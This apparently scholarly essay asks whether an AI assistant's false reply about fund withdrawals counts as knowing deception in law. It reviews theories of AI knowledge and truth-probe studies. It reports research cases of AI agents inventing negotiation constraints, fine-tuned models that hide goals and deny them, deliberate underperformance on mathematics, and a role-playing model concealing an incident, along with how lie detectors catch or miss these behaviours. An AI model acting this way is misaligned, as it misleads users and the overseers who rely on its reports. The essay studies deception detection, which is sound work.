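The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White published an analysis of this kind in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005) and returned to it in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Chopra explains it in a blog post, *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, with an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. A passer-by asks a man whether he knows the time, and the man says yes while still reaching for his phone. His answer sounds natural even though he hasn't seen the time yet, because he can get the information and use it in a moment.

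Chopra and White attribute knowledge of a proposition *p* to an artificial agent if and only if:

1. *p* is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information in *p*;
3. it can use that information to fulfill its role;
4. it gained access to the information through a reliable process.

The second condition excludes facts that a program could reach only through a very long or resource-intensive computation. Chopra accepts that people may apply it more or less strictly. The fourth excludes information that entered the program's memory by chance. He gives the example that Amazon knows his shipping address. The address is correct, the website's software can look it up quickly and uses it to send him books, and the order form recorded it accurately.

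In the fund example, the relevant fact has to be that withdrawals are suspended. The assistant cannot know that the fund allows withdrawals at any time, because that is false. To show that the assistant knew its reply was false, a claimant would have to show that it knew of the suspension and could make the short inference that the reply was therefore false.

The first condition holds because the firm has suspended withdrawals. The second holds if the notice is among the files the assistant can search when it answers, but not if it is a scanned letter on a drive the assistant isn't connected to. The fourth holds if the compliance department published the notice through its usual system, but not if someone mistakenly uploaded an unapproved draft that happened to be right.

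The third condition is harder to apply. The assistant's role is to answer customers' questions, and it has just answered one wrongly. That doesn't prove that it can't use the notice, because a liar also gives wrong answers and can still use what he knows. An investigator would have to try other questions. If the assistant tells an employee that withdrawals are suspended, or mentions the suspension when a customer asks about recent notices, then it can use the information. On Chopra and White's conditions it would then know that withdrawals are suspended, even though it answered this customer wrongly.

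Traditional philosophical accounts of knowledge require belief, but Chopra and White's four conditions require access and use instead. This makes the conditions easy to apply to software but awkward for fraud, where an honest belief is a defense. William Derry met all four conditions for knowing that his company needed the Board of Trade's consent, which he had learned from the Act and could have recalled, but he was not liable.

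Mukherjee and Chang (2026) raise a different doubt in *Operational Agency*, observing that Chopra and White had in mind sophisticated but predictable tools, such as an online shop. A shop's software reads the address field every time it prints a label, so having the address is nearly the same as using it. A language model can process a notice and still produce an answer that conflicts with it. Proof that the assistant usually handles notices correctly is therefore weaker evidence about a particular answer than similar proof about the shop's software would be about a particular label.

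### Intent as a legal tool

Daniel Gervais and John Nay make a related argument about intent in *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026). They think courts and legislators use legal intent to decide when an agreement binds, who deserves blame, and which risks call for stricter duties, and that it has never been simply a report of what goes on in someone's mind.

Gervais and Nay's clearest example comes from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had meant it as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes on electronic contracts go further and recognize agreements that software makes without human review. Gervais and Nay argue that the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. In tort, a defendant can intend a harm he did not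 want if he knew it was substantially certain to follow. Criminal courts infer intent from circumstantial evidence, and they convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' states of mind to them.

Gervais and Nay would therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the particular legal rule. They propose five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** the system chooses its own strategies without human control at the time.
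- **Goal persistence:** it keeps pursuing an objective and adapts when it meets obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** nobody can adequately explain or reconstruct why it behaved as it did.
- **Deployment context:** it works in a high-risk field such as finance or healthcare, or with vulnerable people.

An assistant that answers a single question about withdrawals shows little initiative or persistence. The case against the firm would be stronger if, over several weeks, the assistant tried one argument after another to stop customers from withdrawing their money. Reliance and context count against the firm in both cases because it offers the assistant as a source of answers about people's savings.

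Of these factors, initiative and persistence are evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. Customers' trust, the obscurity of the system's workings and the sensitivity of the field are reasons to hold someone responsible when purpose is hard to prove. That fits Gervais and Nay's theory, but these three factors don't make a purpose any more likely, so they would not help a judge decide whether the assistant was trying to mislead anyone.

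Gervais and Nay would hold a human being or a company responsible. They write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target". They disagree here with Chopra and White, whose book argues for giving artificial agents legal personhood. Gervais and Nay also allow the answer to vary between areas of law, so the same conduct could count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

### Two experiments on persistence and negotiation

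Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server that checks who its users are. While the agent worked, the test environment produced missing software components, file permission errors, network port conflicts, and a corrupted configuration. The order and severity of these failures varied randomly across 50 trials.

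The agent never changed its goal, even in the trials where it gave up. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and hardly ever just repeated the command. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure were active than when conditions were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because small workarounds were then impossible, so the agent had to start again with a new design, sometimes in another programming language. In some trials it wrote complete code that it could not run, and they compare this to a criminal attempt that fails for reasons outside the defendant's control.

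In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license. One had instructions to minimize cost, maximize flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a list of tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds, and the agents wrote terms that were not in their instructions. They also misrepresented their positions, for instance by inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

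Gervais and Nay acknowledge that controlled tests like these do not represent all AI systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also leaves the scoring open to question, because an AI system made the first judgments about what counted as an abandoned goal or a deceptive claim.

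The invented budget ceilings come closest to the fund example. An agent told only to minimize cost doesn't know whether its principal has a budget limit, so it has no basis for announcing one. Under section 526 of the Restatement, it would matter whether the agent *knew* it had no basis, and the experiment does not show whether its internal state included anything like that knowledge. Human negotiators often mention budget ceilings, and a model trained on their writing might mention one because the phrase usually appears at that stage of a negotiation, so the message would look the same whether the agent was bluffing or imitating.

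### From intent to knowledge

Persistence is good evidence of what someone is trying to achieve, but little evidence of what they believe. An assistant could keep trying to keep money in the fund while its internal state represented withdrawals as open. If the four clerks repeated their answer more forcefully, we still could not tell the liar from the one who trusted last year's brochure.

Contract law does not help much either. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court considered what a man's words conveyed, because the buyer was entitled to rely on them. That reasoning could help a customer who says the firm promised him access to his money, but it could not show that anyone knew the promise was false.

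Inferring a state of mind also differs from doing without one. A court that infers knowledge from circumstances treats them as evidence, which the defendant can rebut, as the directors did in *Derry v Peek*. If the circumstances themselves counted as knowledge, evidence of an honest belief would be irrelevant. Corporate liability is a closer precedent, because the law attributes knowledge to a company, which has no mind. But Mukherjee and Chang note that criminal liability of this kind still presupposes a culpable human whose intent the law can impute to the company. There may be no such person in the fund example.

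Mukherjee and Chang's own proposal also relies on observable traits. To trace fault back to people, they would use a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. None of these shows that a system knew a particular fact when it made a particular statement. Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute intent to the AI in criminal law because it cannot be a proper object of blame. They look instead at whether the people who deployed it consciously took an unjustifiable risk. For criminal fraud, this again raises the Law Commission's question of what those people were aware of.

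Some conduct does reveal knowledge, though. Suppose the assistant tells employees that withdrawals are suspended and tells customers that they are open, on the same afternoon and from the same files. Neither a missing notice nor a general tendency to make mistakes would explain the difference. If a human clerk did this, a court would infer that the clerk knew the statement to customers was false. The claimant needs evidence of how the assistant's answers change with the listener, which neither experiment tested.

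### Perrier's measure of corporate knowledge

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) applies the capacity view to whole companies and quantifies it. It builds on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or a phone can function as part of a person's mind. A company's databases, search tools and language models would then be part of its mind. What the company knows depends on how easily and reliably it can establish a fact.

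Perrier calls a sequence of steps for establishing a fact a pipeline. In the fund example, the assistant might search the firm's files, draft an answer from what it finds, and check the draft. Perrier scores such a pipeline as

s = f(T)(1 − e), where f(T) = 1/(1 + T/τ)

Here *T* is the expected effort of finding the fact, which can be measured in seconds, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the pipeline's total error rate. The score lies between 0 and 1. When *T* equals *τ*, *f(T)* is one half. The company's score for a fact is the highest score among its available pipelines. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold that reflects the legal standard and the stakes.

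Suppose the search goes wrong 4 percent of the time, the drafting 2 percent and the check 1 percent. If these errors are independent, the chance that all three steps succeed is 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.931, so *e* is about 0.069. If the whole process takes 2 seconds and the reference time is 60 seconds, *f(T)* is 1/(1 + 2/60), or about 0.968, and *s* is 0.968 × 0.931, or about 0.90. If a clerk had to search a paper archive for a month, *T* would be about 2.6 million seconds and *s* would be close to zero, even if he made no mistakes.

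The result depends heavily on the reference time. Perrier illustrates the measure with a toy simulation of two companies, each searching 62 invented documents. One uses a keyword search that takes about six seconds. The other searches by meaning and has a language model check the results, which takes about two seconds. In the task meant to represent actual knowledge, both answer without error, and they score 0.63 and 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, the first company would not count as knowing the fact, even though its search found it. Those scores imply a reference time of ten seconds. If it were sixty seconds, the same keyword search would score about 0.91, and the company would count as knowing the fact. A court would need a reason to choose one reference time over the other, and fraud law doesn't provide one.

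The formula also has no term for what the search finds. The same search settles whether withdrawals are open or suspended, so both propositions get the same score. The 0.90 measures how well the firm can find the answer, not which answer is true. Perrier does not keep these separate in an example about a medical device. A reliable check finds a failure rate of 0.1 percent, twice the permitted maximum, and Perrier describes the result as a low score that shows the safety claim to be false. But a fast and reliable check should score highly whatever failure rate it finds.

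### Finding out and knowing

The most serious objection to the capacity view is that it treats what someone could easily have found out as something they knew. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the auditors in *Hochfelder* this way. If ready access were enough for knowledge, many careless mistakes would count as fraud. A firm that bought a better search engine would also count as lying more often, even if its staff and its assistant told customers the same things as before.

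Clark's example of the man with the phone shows the difficulty too. Suppose he says "three o'clock" without checking his phone, and it is four. He has ready access to the right time, so in Clark's sense he knows it. Yet nobody would say that he is lying on the ground that he knows it is four.

The best reply is Perrier's distinction between actual and constructive knowledge. A company has actual knowledge only if it ran a pipeline to establish the fact and a cautious estimate of that pipeline's score meets a high threshold. Constructive knowledge covers what the company ought to have known, and requires only that a sufficiently good pipeline was available, even if nobody ran it. For willful blindness, Perrier looks for a deliberate choice not to run a cheap and reliable pipeline. If the log shows that the assistant retrieved the notice before it replied, the firm may have had actual knowledge.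 If the assistant answered without searching, the firm had constructive knowledge at most. A defender of the capacity view can then say that fraud requires actual knowledge, and that constructive knowledge is enough only for negligence and other claims where the test is what the defendant ought to have known.

This meets much of the objection, but a claimant who relies on an executed search is relying on an event, and so no longer on capacity alone. Perrier also departs from the limit on constructive knowledge in one example, where a bank has the data and staff to build a modern system for detecting money laundering but keeps an old one to save money. Perrier suggests that a regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of the laundering, even though the bank does not have the better system. But a claim about what the bank should have built is an ordinary negligence claim.

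A system that has run the search may still have made an honest mistake. Suppose two clerks open the suspension notice. One understands it and lies, while the other misreads the date and believes the suspension has ended. The log is the same for both, but only the first has committed deceit. The error rate *e* estimates how often a process goes wrong over many cases, so it can't show whether the process went wrong in this one.

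### What a truth probe would add

On the capacity view, a truth probe could help a claimant with Chopra and White's third condition, though it isn't required to prove knowledge. An investigator could run the same customer question with and without the notice and compare the probe's scores for "the fund allows withdrawals at any time". If the score is much lower with the notice, the information has probably reached the model in a form it can use. An intervention like Marks and Tegmark's could then test whether this difference affects the answer. Together with the search log, these results would be better evidence about the particular reply than the assistant's general record.

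A probe could also be a step in a pipeline, because Perrier allows a calibrated classifier to do the checking. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For instance, it should be right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. The firm would first have to calibrate the probe on questions like the ones its customers ask.

Perrier's account differs from the first view when nobody reads the alerts. If the firm runs a fast, well-tested probe on every reply and the probe marks the answer about withdrawals as false, the firm has carried out a procedure and recorded the result. Perrier would treat that record as grounds for actual knowledge, much like a corporate admission, even if no employee opened the log. This removes the advantage of leaving alerts unread, although a firm could still avoid actual knowledge by never running the probe.

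For Gervais and Nay, a reliable probe would matter mainly because it makes the system less opaque. They would let courts draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system but can't explain its behavior. A probe reading might supply part of that explanation, and it could help either side.

The capacity view is least convincing when it conflicts with the probe evidence. Suppose the assistant retrieved the notice, it normally uses such notices correctly, and a reliable probe indicates that the model treated its reply to this customer as true. All four of Chopra and White's conditions hold, so on their account the assistant knew that withdrawals were suspended. But the probe suggests that the assistant was much more like the clerk who misread the date, who would not be liable for deceit under *Derry v Peek*.

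## The view that a belief state inside the model can count as knowledge

The clerk who misread the suspension notice and the clerk who understood it and lied had the same document and differed only in what they believed. On a third view, that difference can also exist inside a model. Suppose the assistant has an internal state that represents withdrawals as suspended, and that state guides its behavior as a belief guides a person's. If the assistant then replies that the fund is open, it contradicts what it believes, so the reply is a knowing falsehood. The assistant need not be conscious, because on this view a state is a belief if it functions as one.

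The philosophers who have studied what makes an internal state a belief were not writing about fraud, and they do not themselves conclude that such a state could count as legal knowledge. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when an internal state is enough like a belief for the word to be useful. They also answer the kind of argument made in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, that a model only predicts words and so believes nothing. In their view, this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, but people still track the truth in many areas. Keeping track of which statements are true could likewise help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a plausible hypothesis and accept that models may turn out to have no such states.

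### Carrying information and believing

The fact that people can learn the capital of France from a language model doesn't show that the model knows it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can also learn it from a dictionary, and can learn which animals passed by from tracks in the snow. The dictionary and the snow carry information but don't know anything. A truth probe that separates true from false statements may likewise have found only information in the model, rather than knowledge.

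According to Hofweber and colleagues, a belief also needs a standard of correctness, by which it is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. When a model is trained on text alone, the only function of its internal states is to help predict the next token. A state that misrepresented the world but helped predict the text well would serve that function properly. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think a model with only this training may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail. Most commercial models receive further training, in which human raters score their answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become the standard for the internal states, which would make them beliefs.

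Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, which had only been trained on text. On this argument, the truth direction they found carried information about truth but was not a belief. There is a stronger case that the firm's assistant has beliefs, because it was also trained on human ratings, although raters reward many things besides truth. Herrmann and Levinstein say this kind of training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

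The argument also implies that an assistant trained only to keep customers invested could not lie, because its states would never have acquired truth as a standard. That would favor the least scrupulous developer. For legal purposes, it seems better to ask what a state does when the assistant replies than what the developer rewarded when the state was forming.

### Four criteria and how to test them

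Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the states a probe decodes should mostly be correct on matters the model ought to get right. If a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs well. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language makes a similar assumption, and starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Investigators can test accuracy by running statements with settled answers through the model and counting how many the probe classifies correctly. For the fund assistant, they could load notices about fifty funds, some open and some suspended, and see whether the probe distinguishes the two groups.

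Passing that test is not enough, because the true statements in any list of settled facts also share other properties, and may, for instance, all be easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. The probes were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

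Coherence requires a statement and its negation to get opposite readings, and two wordings of the same claim to get similar ones. In the fund example, "the fund allows withdrawals" and "the fund has not suspended withdrawals" should score about the same. The method should also work on combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Nobody has to know the right answer to run this test, so it is useful when the parties disagree about the facts. For example, it is unknown whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent representation should not mark both that claim and its negation as true. Coherence alone is also too weak, though, because the set of things most people in the West believe is fairly coherent too.

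Uniformity means that one way of decoding the state works across subjects. If the direction for truth flipped between statements about cities and statements about numbers, the representation would not be uniform. The test is to train a probe on one subject and try it on another. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction for statements about cities was almost at right angles to the one for their negations. They describe the requirement as practical. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new one. An expert witness would face this problem, because she would have to train her probe on statements whose truth is agreed and apply it to the reply in dispute.

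The use criterion requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a person going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation. The test is harder to design for most beliefs, because nobody understands the model's overall method of producing text, and an honest system would use the same belief differently from a deceptive one. Lawyers could dispute whether a state must pass this test to count as knowledge, but passing it strengthens the case that the state is knowledge.

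### Identical denials, one of them a lie

Until recently there was little evidence that a probe could pick out statements a model itself believed false, as opposed to statements that are false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide some. They work at FAR.AI, a research organization, and they deliberately leave aside intent to deceive. Under their definition, a conversation contains a knowing falsehood if the model's last reply asserts at least one statement *s* that the model believes is false in the context *C*, which they write as

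Bel_M(¬*s* | *C*)

where *M* is the model, ¬*s* means "not *s*", and *C* is everything that came before the reply, including any reasoning the model wrote out.

They accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that states it.
2. The model says it with high probability once researchers remove whatever was pushing the model to say the opposite.
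3. The model performs well on training material that it could not have mastered without taking the claim to be true.

The first ground applies to the fund assistant as soon as the suspension notice is in its context. That rule is practical for labeling thousands of examples, but it is too broad for deceit because it would also cover the clerk who misread the date with clear evidence in front of him. The second ground is closer to what a court would want. Investigators could remove an instruction to keep customers invested, ask the same question again, and check whether the assistant now answers that withdrawals are suspended.

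Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 conversations. They made about three quarters of these by adding a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to conversations from existing datasets. Almost all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so whether a statement is labelled false does not depend on which model is speaking. The simplest probes were sets of linear classifiers like the one described earlier. The most complex was a small neural network that takes input from six layers of the model across the whole final exchange. In many tests, the researchers appended a question about the reply and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

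The hidden-goal test is the most relevant to the law. Researchers had fine-tuned models to pursue a goal, such as inventing citations when someone asks about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two such models the same question about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of conversations had the same structure, so a person reading them could not tell which set contained the lies. The most complex probe used the models' activations to separate lies from honest denials, with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. At the chosen cutoff, it caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

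That is strong evidence that something inside the models varies with what they were trained to be, even when their words do not. But if 100 of 10,000 answers were knowing falsehoods, as assumed earlier, only about 24 percent of the flags in the firm's logs would be correct.

Across the eight models tested, the AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7 percent for five, 81 and 83 percent for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 63 percent for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right about the last model and the label was wrong, because the model did not believe it had the goal in that context. The AUROC rose to 93 percent when they included an example of the bad mathematics in the conversation. They may be correct, but if researchers can explain the probe's misses this way, it is hard to show that the method fails.

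They also compared the probe with a simpler measure, the probability the model itself assigned to admitting the falsehood rather than denying it. The simpler measure's median AUROC across the eight models was 91.3 percent, slightly above the complex probe's 90.8. An investigator with access to those probabilities might therefore do about as well without a probe.

### Political questions and answer keys

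Another test used 90 open-ended questions on politically sensitive subjects that models developed in China are known to make false statements about. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each answer, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. On every model except the smallest, all the probes reached an AUROC of at least 98 percent. The judge could assess whether an answer was false but not whether the model believed it, so the labels depend on the assumption that the models had learned the facts in training. The probes might also have responded partly to the official style of the false answers, which a reader could notice without a probe.

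A further experiment comes closer to ground 2. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. For most of the models, the complex probe distinguished almost perfectly between answers that matched the model's original one and answers that did not. But the hint looked like an answer key, and a person who sees one may sincerely change their mind. If the model did the same, its new answer was not a lie, and the probe had detected its reliance on the hint.

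### An earlier failure on the same models

Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from a study with much less encouraging results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models of seven kinds and checked that each held the belief it was hiding. They kept only answers in which the written reasoning stated the belief, and they tested whether the belief also showed up in other tasks. One model had learned to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French.

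The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing gives 0.5. An earlier type of linear probe had a median score of 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. The score of a probe trained on answers to the question "did you lie?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that could read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

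Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more training data and more complex probes, which may account for much of the difference. The choice of cutoff matters too. The linear probe that did little better than chance in Cooney and colleagues' test still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranked many lies above honest answers, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. When Hollinsworth and colleagues plotted the results for their eight models, they set each cutoff using that model's own honest answers, but an investigator examining a real assistant might not know which of its answers were honest. Cutoff problems have already affected published results in this field. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code of an influential earlier study, and after they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

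Researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they can already detect by some other means, because they must first show that the model believes what it denies. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, and better probes will not remove it. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, kept only lies that an AI monitor could recognize from the written reasoning. Their probe could find such lies after the researchers hid the reasoning, but this is weaker evidence that a probe would work on a model that never writes its belief down.

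### What else a probe might read

If a probe marks the assistant's reply as false, the firm's expert will look for another explanation. The probe might track what people commonly say, which on familiar facts is mostly true. Or, because Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on replies that contradict earlier text, it might detect the contradiction rather than the assistant's disbelief. Investigators could check this second explanation by giving the assistant a suspension notice marked as a rejected draft. The reply that the fund is open would still contradict the notice, but an assistant that understood the marking would have no reason to think the reply false. The hidden-goal test counts against the second explanation, because nothing in the visible conversation contradicted the denials.

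Familiarity is a third candidate. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied 16 models using statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and two kinds were neither. The first kind came from well-known fiction, such as a claim about the location of Bikini Bottom. The second concerned things the researchers had made up, such as a city called Norminsk, which could not have been in any model's training data.

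The researchers first trained probes to separate the true statements from everything else. Then they retrained them with the made-up statements labeled as true, and counted how many real truths the new probes no longer classified as true. This happened to 2.1 percent of the true statements about cities, 4.5 percent of those about medical treatments, and 32.7 percent of those about words. When they relabeled the fictional statements instead, the figures were 0.4, 0.6 and 4.1 percent. For cities, labeling random numbers as true had nearly the same effect as labeling the made-up statements as true, at 1.8 percent. So the line a probe draws between true and unfamiliar statements is easy to shift, at least for words. The model's activations were the same throughout, so the result shows that a probe's readings can depend on how researchers label unfamiliar material, not that anything in the model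 changed.

Dies and colleagues also tested the models' behavior by putting 100 made-up statements into the prompt and then asking whether a real one was correct. For cities, the models stopped accepting 36.3 percent of the true statements, which was more than half of the approximately 61 percent they had accepted at first. With statements from fiction, the figure was 26.1 percent. They did not test a list of ordinary statements, so some of the change may come from putting any long list before the question.

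The firm's expert can point out that a fund's name and current status are the kind of information missing from a model's training data. The claimant's expert should therefore validate the probe on statements about other obscure funds, not only on statements about capital cities.

### Implanted beliefs

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see how a probe classifies it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In most experiments they used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. To implant a claim, they wrote persuasive prompts, edited the model's internal numbers directly, or fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim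 were true.

The researchers judged how deep a belief was by whether the model applied it in related tasks, whether it survived counterargument, and whether its internal representation resembled that of a true statement. A model that believed the claim about cakes should use 450°F when writing software for an oven, and perhaps also when estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. The researchers had another model argue against each belief over four turns. Fine-tuned beliefs usually survived, except for the most absurd ones. Prompted beliefs affected related tasks, but the model often gave them up during the argument.

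Ordinary truth probes did not detect this difference. Whether the researchers had used prompting or fine-tuning, the probes mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a prompted model "knows" the claim is false. If so, the probes classified the claim as true even though the prompted model did not really believe it.

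They then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, then trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The new probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before then. Even a successful detection did not prove that the model disbelieved the claim. The researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

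The suspension notice also reaches the assistant through its prompt, so any belief it has about the suspension might be shallow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even a model specially trained to adopt facts from its prompt abandoned them when someone challenged it over several turns. But the notice is true and, unlike the claim about cakes, does not contradict anything the model learned in training. The law also does not require a belief that would survive a challenge. A clerk who would have changed his mind after a few minutes' argument still had the knowledge when he spoke to the customer. The more serious worry is that the assistant was only going along with the notice, as someone accepts a premise for the sake of discussion. To rule that out, investigators would need evidence from its behavior as well as from the probe.

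### Reflexes and changing beliefs

Behavior brings its own problems, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are open to talk of belief. They would say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does.

Their first concern is that misleading behavior may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead has no view about what the predator thinks, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing something similar. The model may still know that its answer is false, or the training may have taught it that a different answer is correct when Alice asks, in which case it believes what it says. If the firm had trained its assistant to say that the firm's funds allow withdrawals at any time, the assistant might say so without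 using anything it computed from the notice.

They also argue that a model's beliefs depend on context much more than a person's or an animal's do. An assistant that says in a neutral test that withdrawals are suspended may not have believed this while talking to the customer under different instructions. This weakens Hollinsworth and colleagues' second ground. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require beliefs to remain stable over time, though they suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation.

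A chatbot's beliefs are also hard to identify because its only behavior is talk. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that he acts on what he denies. If a chatbot says one thing and then the opposite, it is not obvious which statement represents its belief. Investigators can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants, but it is much less clear what a model wants, if anything. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions. In the fund example, the evidence would be much better if the assistant also handled withdrawal requests. Suppose it tells a customer that the fund is open, then minutes later holds back the customer's request and records the suspension as the reason. It would then have acted on the suspension notice after contradicting it to the customer.

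Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because behavior is weak evidence of belief. But a probe must be tested against examples of lies and honest statements, which researchers still have to identify largely from behavior. This limits how confident an expert could be, though it does not make the view false. A probe reading of "true" would not settle the question in the firm's favor either. Smith and colleagues mention that a chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without any internal feature that represents it. A model might similarly behave as though it believed something without having a single state that a probe could find.

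### The model's belief or a character's

Companies usually give their assistants a name and a manner, and a model can take on almost any character, so it is not always clear whether a probe detects what the model believes or what the character would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on a distinction between a model that only plays a role and one that has in some sense become the character.

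Smith and colleagues found apparent examples of each. In one, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House and that there had been an incident it could hide from the President. The model assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. After prompts like this, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying almost always returned it to its own identity. In another experiment, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini was very difficult to talk out of this, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief about what it was.

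Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward renting computing power from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for users of the free service. When it denied the goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies, with a false-positive rate of 2 percent. The probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character who serves free users might be said to believe it has no hidden goal.

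For fraud, the relevant belief is the one held when the customer gets the answer. A clerk who adopts a cheerful manner and a different name at work is still responsible for what he tells customers, because they take it as fact. So if the probe marks the reply as false while the assistant is speaking as the firm's character, the fact that it was playing a character is a weak defense. The case is harder if a firm sets up its assistant so that the character facing customers represents the fund as open, while the same model represents it as suspended when talking to staff. On this view, the reply to customers might be an honest mistake, like that of the clerk with last year's brochure, and any fraud would have been committed by whoever arranged the setup.

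### The fund example, version A

In version A, the assistant processes the notice before it replies, and a well-tested probe classifies the reply as false. Investigators then reverse the internal state that produced this result, so that the probe classifies the reply as true, and the assistant's answer changes.

That last step needs care because a liar does not always change his story when his belief changes. A clerk who wants to keep money in the fund would say it was open whether or not he believed it. Suppose the assistant sends a withdrawal form and a payment date with its answer when a fund is open, but in this case it only said that the fund was open. If reversing the state makes it send the form too, and equally large changes in random directions do not, then the assistant gave its original reply partly because it represented withdrawals as suspended.

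These facts count against several of the firm's alternative explanations. A probe that tracked common opinion would probably have scored the reply as true, because many funds do allow withdrawals at any time. A drilled reflex would not have depended on the notice. William Derry did not have the Board of Trade's requirement in mind when the prospectus went out, whereas in Version A the assistant's state was active when it replied and affected the answer.

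If the state counts as a belief and the assistant as the speaker, version A compares with the legal tests as follows.

| Test | What version A would establish | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Derry v Peek* | No honest belief in the reply | Intention that the customer act on it |
| Restatement section 526 | Knowledge that the facts are not as stated | Intention that the customer rely on it |
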